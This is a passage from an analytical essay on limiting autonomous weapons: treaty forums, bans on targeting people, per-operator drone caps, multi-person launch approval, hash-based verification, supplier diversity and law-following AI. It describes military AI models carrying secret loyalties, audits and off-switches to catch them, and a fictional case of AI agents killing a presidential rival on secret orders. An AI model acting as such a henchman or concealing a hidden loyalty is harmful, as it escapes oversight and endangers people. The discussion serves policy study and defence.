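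The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Stop Killer Robots had already identified the Assembly as a possible forum if the CCW failed. The latest resolution had the support of 163 states, so there would probably be enough votes to adopt a treaty there.

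Panama raised a way to pursue a new protocol within the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can demand a conference on one, and the 70 that wanted to negotiate in September already exceeded the 65 required. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention, which in practice means consensus again.

South Africa, which wants negotiations, cautioned against moving them to another forum, and Russia called such a move counterproductive. Many supporters of a treaty seem to fear that it would end up like the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. That worry is more serious for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines, because mines were seldom decisive for the armies that gave them up, while many officers think autonomy will decide the next war.

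The landmine treaty has also weakened. By February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left it because of the threat from Russia. These governments would face the same pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a ban they expect to abandon in a crisis would do little good. A rule like the ICRC's, which would let them keep their interceptors, might last longer than a complete ban.

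### A convention about war

The elements concern whether an individual attack is lawful. Nothing in these positions is mainly about how many people are needed to carry out the killing. In their speeches at the September preparatory meeting, Russia, Britain, China, India, France and the United States didn't mention mass killing or soldiers who might refuse to take part.

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch warned that a dictator could use robots against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that states might use such weapons to suppress domestic enemies. The argument seems to have faded once the talks moved to the CCW, largely because of what that convention covers. It applies to wars between states and, since a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but expressly excludes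 riots and other internal disturbances. A deployment of troops to a parliament, like the one in Seoul in 2024, would fall outside it unless it grew into an armed conflict.

Human rights law does apply to such a night, and it allows deadly force only as a last resort. The narrowing in September, from international law as a whole to the laws of war, is therefore more important than it looks, because it removed the text's only reference to law that applies beyond the battlefield. The delegations that asked for the change may have seen it as a technical matter, since the CCW has always been about war.

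Even the draft's limits on scale would have done little to prevent a large attack, because they applied to each weapon separately and did not limit how many one person could launch. If one officer launched 1,000 drones, each limited to one attack, one hour and one district, every drone could comply with the draft.

The General Assembly has gone somewhat further. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. These affect how many people die, but the resolution doesn't address how many people have to agree to the killing.

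The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closest to addressing the risk that a few people could cause mass harm. The ICRC gives other reasons for the ban, such as the danger to civilians and surrendering soldiers and the risk that police forces would use these weapons. But a government planning a coup or a massacre needs weapons that attack people, and if armies were not allowed to develop autonomous ones, it would have to rely on soldiers, who can refuse.

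## Which limits would keep many people necessary?

Several proposals might prevent a small group from causing mass harm. They include banning autonomous weapons that target people, capping the number of drones per operator, dividing command of military robots among many officers, and training the robots to refuse illegal orders. Supporters usually defend these proposals on other grounds, such as protecting civilians. This section compares them by how many people could still refuse to take part in an act of mass harm, or stop it, and by whether anyone could enforce the rule.

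Suppose an officer wants to send 1,000 armed drones against a crowd. Assume, purely for illustration, that each person whose participation the rules require has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others.

| Rule | People needed | Chance that at least one refuses | Average share of drones held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| At most ten drones per operator per day | 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
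| No autonomous attacks on people, so one pilot per drone | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Five people must all approve the launch | 5 | 23% | 23% |

With more operators, at least one will almost certainly object, but on average 950 drones still fly unless an objector can warn someone who can stop the rest. If five people must all approve the attack, the group is less likely to include an objector, but a single refusal stops the whole attack. The approvers should come from different institutions to keep their judgments independent.

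### Weapons that may not target people

The ICRC's proposed ban would require the most people, because a pilot would have to choose each victim. It might also slow the spread of autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office warned in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could find it increasingly easy to get them. Each state would have to enforce the ban in its own forces, and other states could impose sanctions if they found a breach.

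However, a drone that may legally hunt tanks needs only a different target profile to hunt people, and even consumer cameras can recognise a person. A government would still have to find technicians willing to make the illegal change, but a handful of loyal ones would be enough. The ban would work better against a massacre that an army drifts into than against one that leaders have planned for months.

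If a time limit shuts a drone down after an hour, somebody has to launch another, and that person can refuse. The experts' December 2025 draft limited each weapon but not each operator. A daily cap on the number of drones each operator can launch would close that gap. If the cap applied only to each batch, one operator could send a hundred batches of ten in a row.

A cap might also be easier for reluctant states to accept than constant supervision, because it governs only the decision to launch. Turkey's delegate said that the September text should not be read as requiring constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript.

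### Checking a software setting

Inspectors can't easily see whether a drone obeys any of these rules. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a drone that a pilot can also fly. States are also unlikely to let foreigners read their weapons' code, which is hard to interpret even if nobody has disguised it. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) describes this as a common objection. Even if a weapon passed an inspection, its owner could upload a different version of its software soon afterwards, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024).

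Altmann and Gubrud therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record and that reveals nothing about its contents.
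3. An international body collects the hashes during regular inspections.
4. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the body asks for some of the original records. If they produce the same hashes, nobody has changed them since.

Inspectors could check a random sample of attacks. If a state broke the rule in 1% of its attacks, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one breach (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would still have to recognise the breach. A matching hash shows only that a record is unchanged, and an officer could have staged the record from the start. Altmann accepts that cheating needs more study.

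Jamming can also leave a drone's record incomplete. A drone that destroys itself would have to send its record back before the attack. If it loses its link 500 metres from a truck, the record can show that a pilot marked the truck but not that the drone hit it.

The scheme may work better for checking how many people were involved than how well they exercised control. For example, if one operator's name appears on 200 attacks in the same minute, the state has broken a cap of ten per operator. Altmann also suggests looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could handle.

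Investigators can get evidence from wreckage without the attacker's help. Kallenborn considers a drone's inability to receive remote commands strong evidence of autonomy, and the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence against it. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia had no way to receive remote commands, but a more careful army could make its drones destroy their computers.

Checking records afterwards could deter an army that expects to fight for years and needs allies. It would do little to deter a coup or a single massacre, because the people who would have to hand over the records might by then be running the country.

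### Inspecting drone factories

Stuart Russell wants inspections before any attack, perhaps modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants under the 1993 treaty. He told Breaking Defense that nobody could find everyone who makes a few armed drones, but that a treaty would stop open mass production and inspectors could detect secret attempts. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed tamper-proof tags, visits to declared sites and forensic analysis under a treaty organisation (ICRAC, 2018).

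Chemical inspectors can look for particular substances and equipment, but a simple autonomous weapon needs mostly ordinary parts and code. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* describes the technology as spreading in all directions from many, often commercial, sources. The world makes about 16 million drones a year, so a thousand hidden ones would be about 0.006% of annual output.

Inspectors could more realistically look for stockpiles of a million drones, or for drones stored with their explosives already fitted. This would limit states more than small groups. More people would also be likely to notice a build-up, though none of them could refuse a launch.

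Forethought adds that inspectors should judge a factory by what it could make, not by its intended purpose. A plant that makes delivery drones needs oversight too if it could quickly and quietly switch to weapons. This would subject many ordinary companies to inspection, and they would resist. States have also become somewhat less willing to accept inspection. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that independent verification has declined since the 1990s.

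### Who may give the order?

A government can inspect its own army much more easily than a rival's. Forethought proposes that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and suggests two ways to ensure this. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general could use the whole force only through them. Or a large force could act together only after several people approved its orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of plan and possibly a court veto.

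The second design would stop an attack more often in the 1,000-drone example. Weapons could enforce it by rejecting any order without enough digital signatures. A legislature could write the rule into law, and its auditors could send mock orders to test it.

A serious objection to requiring several people's approval is that some of them may be dead or out of reach in a war. If each of five approvers has a 10% chance of being unreachable, all five are available only 59% of the time. Requiring approval from any four raises the chance of having enough approvers to 92%. But if each approver has a 30% chance of rejecting a dangerous order, the chance of blocking it falls from 83% to 47%. Naming deputies in advance would reduce the need for this compromise.

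The rule would also have to bind the head of government. American nuclear missile crews need two officers to launch, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch alone. A president could also dismiss approvers until the rest agreed. If a new approver's signature didn't count for the first month, sudden dismissals would do little to help a plotter.

### Several suppliers and better audits

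Buying drones from several manufacturers offers no protection against a secret loyalty if one AI company's model wrote the software for all of them. Forethought therefore wants different AI developers behind the weapons as well as different manufacturers. A defence ministry could require this in its contracts and make suppliers disclose which models they used.

Using several independent suppliers may help a plotter who needs only a tenth of the robots, because corrupting any one supplier would be enough. It would be safer if each weapon fired only when programs from two independent suppliers agreed. A plotter with a 30% chance of controlling each supplier would then have a 9% chance of controlling both. But a fault in either program would also stop the weapon. If each program fails 2% of the time, about 4% of the weapons won't fire. Armies would probably accept that failure rate more readily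 for a guard robot than for an interceptor.

Audits could catch a model with secret loyalties before anyone used it. Methods that examine only a model's answers have mostly failed, so Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and code, and the history of changes to that code. It also recommends dividing development among separate teams, and saving a hash of the finished model in several places so that anyone could later check that the army was running the version the auditors approved.

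A company's chief executive could withhold or forge these records. An army can refuse to buy a model without them, but a government in a hurry might buy it anyway, and a president who wanted a loyal model certainly would. Auditors may notice that a model is loyal to someone, but they can stop this only if somebody is required to act on their findings.

Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that runs on fixed code, so that it works even if the AI doesn't obey. The switch can't reach a drone without a radio link, and whoever controls it gains power over the army, as the satellite speed cap in Ukraine showed. Sharing control of the switch would protect against misuse but slow its use in an emergency.

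Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but hopes that many potential plotters would never act without an easy opportunity. It also argued in 2025 that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own. That argument looks less reassuring now that the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a security risk for insisting on its terms.

### Could the machine refuse?

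A robot that reliably refused illegal orders would make it harder for a plotter to manage without people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break certain laws. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it helps their user.

In one fictional example, a president facing defeat in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. She sends the order through an AI adviser, so no officer has to agree. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human assassin might have feared prison, but an AI has no innate fear of punishment, according to a shorter version of the argument in Lawfare.

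O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing AI agents before they take sensitive government jobs, and barring those that fail. Congress could also declare official acts by untested agents void. Chips might be designed to run only certified agents, though that would need new technology. On a benchmark of legal reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) applied rules correctly in 82% of cases, but models recalled the rules correctly in only 59%. Newer models are presumably better, but such tests don't measure whether a model would refuse a determined commander or notice that he was lying about the facts.

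Human soldiers set a low standard for refusing unlawful orders. Nohle (2026) writes in *Reforming Military Obedience* that American law requires them to disobey only "manifestly" unlawful orders, and cites research that people tend to obey even when they have no legal duty to. A machine could do better, but its refusals would depend on whoever wrote its rules, and every copy would repeat any mistake in them.

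O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's own values as the source of those rules. Elected legislatures pass laws, and courts settle disputes about them. But they leave several difficult questions open:

- American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether Congress could order robots to ignore them.
- A robot could try to predict what a court would say, but many disputes about presidential power never reach a court.
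- If one judge's ruling changed how every robot behaved, that judge would have enormous power. Panels of randomly chosen judges might help.
- In an autocracy, a law-following robot would enforce repressive laws.

Armies also disagree about when soldiers should refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard explain that German practice, unlike American law, requires orders to respect human dignity and serve the needs of the service. Their article, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, proposes "robot rules of engagement" to decide when a machine should refuse. Existing law may be a poor guide. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that many laws depend on a person's intent, and that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale.

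Robots sent to South Korea's National Assembly in 2024 would have had to judge on the spot whether the president's martial law decree was lawful. Soldiers who were unsure could move slowly and wait to see what happened, but a robot would do so only if somebody had planned for it.

A simpler rule would leave less to interpret. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. The weapons might confuse citizens with invaders in civilian clothes, and a plotter could exploit that by calling protesters foreign agents. But if the weapons held fire whenever they were unsure, people would have to decide whether to shoot.

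Somebody could still rewrite the rule, so changing it should need at least as many approvals as a large attack. The rules should also be public where possible. Private companies now write much of the software that determines whether a weapon behaves lawfully, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, so their engineers help write the rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants lawmakers to set the limits, so that basic rights are not "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". More people would then share the decision, although a ruler who controls the legislature could still change the limits.

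Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), objects to machine refusal for another reason. If a machine blocks an officer's illegal order, the officer has neither obeyed the law nor broken it, and has lost some of the ability to choose to obey it. This matters more for blame than for preventing a massacre. But officers who expect the machine to catch illegal orders may check them less carefully, so machine refusal should add to human approval and never replace it.

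### Would the side with more people lose?

An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Altmann thinks faster reactions are probably the strongest military reason for autonomous weapons. He also warns that honest states may secretly keep banned weapons because they fear their rivals are doing so.

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to require human approval, with invented payoffs. Each gets 3 if both require it. If neither does, each gets 2, because accidents and coups are more likely. If only one requires it, that state gets 0 and its rival, which can act faster, gets 2.5. A state that thinks its rival will require approval with probability p expects 3p if it requires approval too and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it should require approval only if p is above 80%.

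Verification could raise each state's confidence in its rival. Rules that put the slower state at less of a disadvantage would reduce the confidence needed. If that state got 1 instead of 0, for instance because its defensive weapons were exempt, 67% confidence would be enough. But if a faster state could get more than 3 by being the only one to drop human approval, it would do so even if it fully trusted its rival. A treaty would not last long in that case without penalties large enough to remove the incentive.

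The disadvantage depends on the rule:

- **Joint approval** costs little before a planned raid, but much more when an army must answer a surprise attack within minutes.
- **A cap on drones per operator** is cheaper than it sounds. Ukraine plans to build 10 million drones in 2026, or about 27,000 a day. With a cap of ten a day, launching them all would take about 2,700 operators, in an army of several hundred thousand.
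- **A ban on targeting people** probably costs the most. Terminal guidance would remain legal, but a pilot would have to find each soldier first, which takes time that an outnumbered army may not have.

A government in a long war would probably abandon a limit that led to the deaths of thousands of its soldiers, as several of Russia's neighbours abandoned the landmine treaty. Limits on large attacks and on command seem more likely to last. A rule against using armed robots on a country's own citizens weakens the country in war even less, because the robots that guard a parliament aren't fighting a foreign army.

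### A government's own citizens

A treaty on the conduct of war may not cover those robots. Altmann's rule requires human control of each attack "in armed conflict", so a police force could use autonomous weapons against a protest without breaking it. The CCW has the same gap. A government could therefore follow every limit on its army in war and still replace its riot police with autonomous weapons.

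The Chemical Weapons Convention covers more, because it bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them. A government that gasses its own people therefore breaks the treaty, although police may still use tear gas, which is banned as a method of warfare. A ban on possessing autonomous weapons that target people could also cover police forces, unless states added a similar exception. Enforcement would still be difficult. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and the treaty's inspectors later blamed the Syrian air force for several gas attacks on Syrian towns.

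National laws could close the gap sooner in democracies. Legislatures could ban armed autonomous robots from policing, and courts could hear citizens' complaints without waiting for a war or a treaty. Cities can set such limits too. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.
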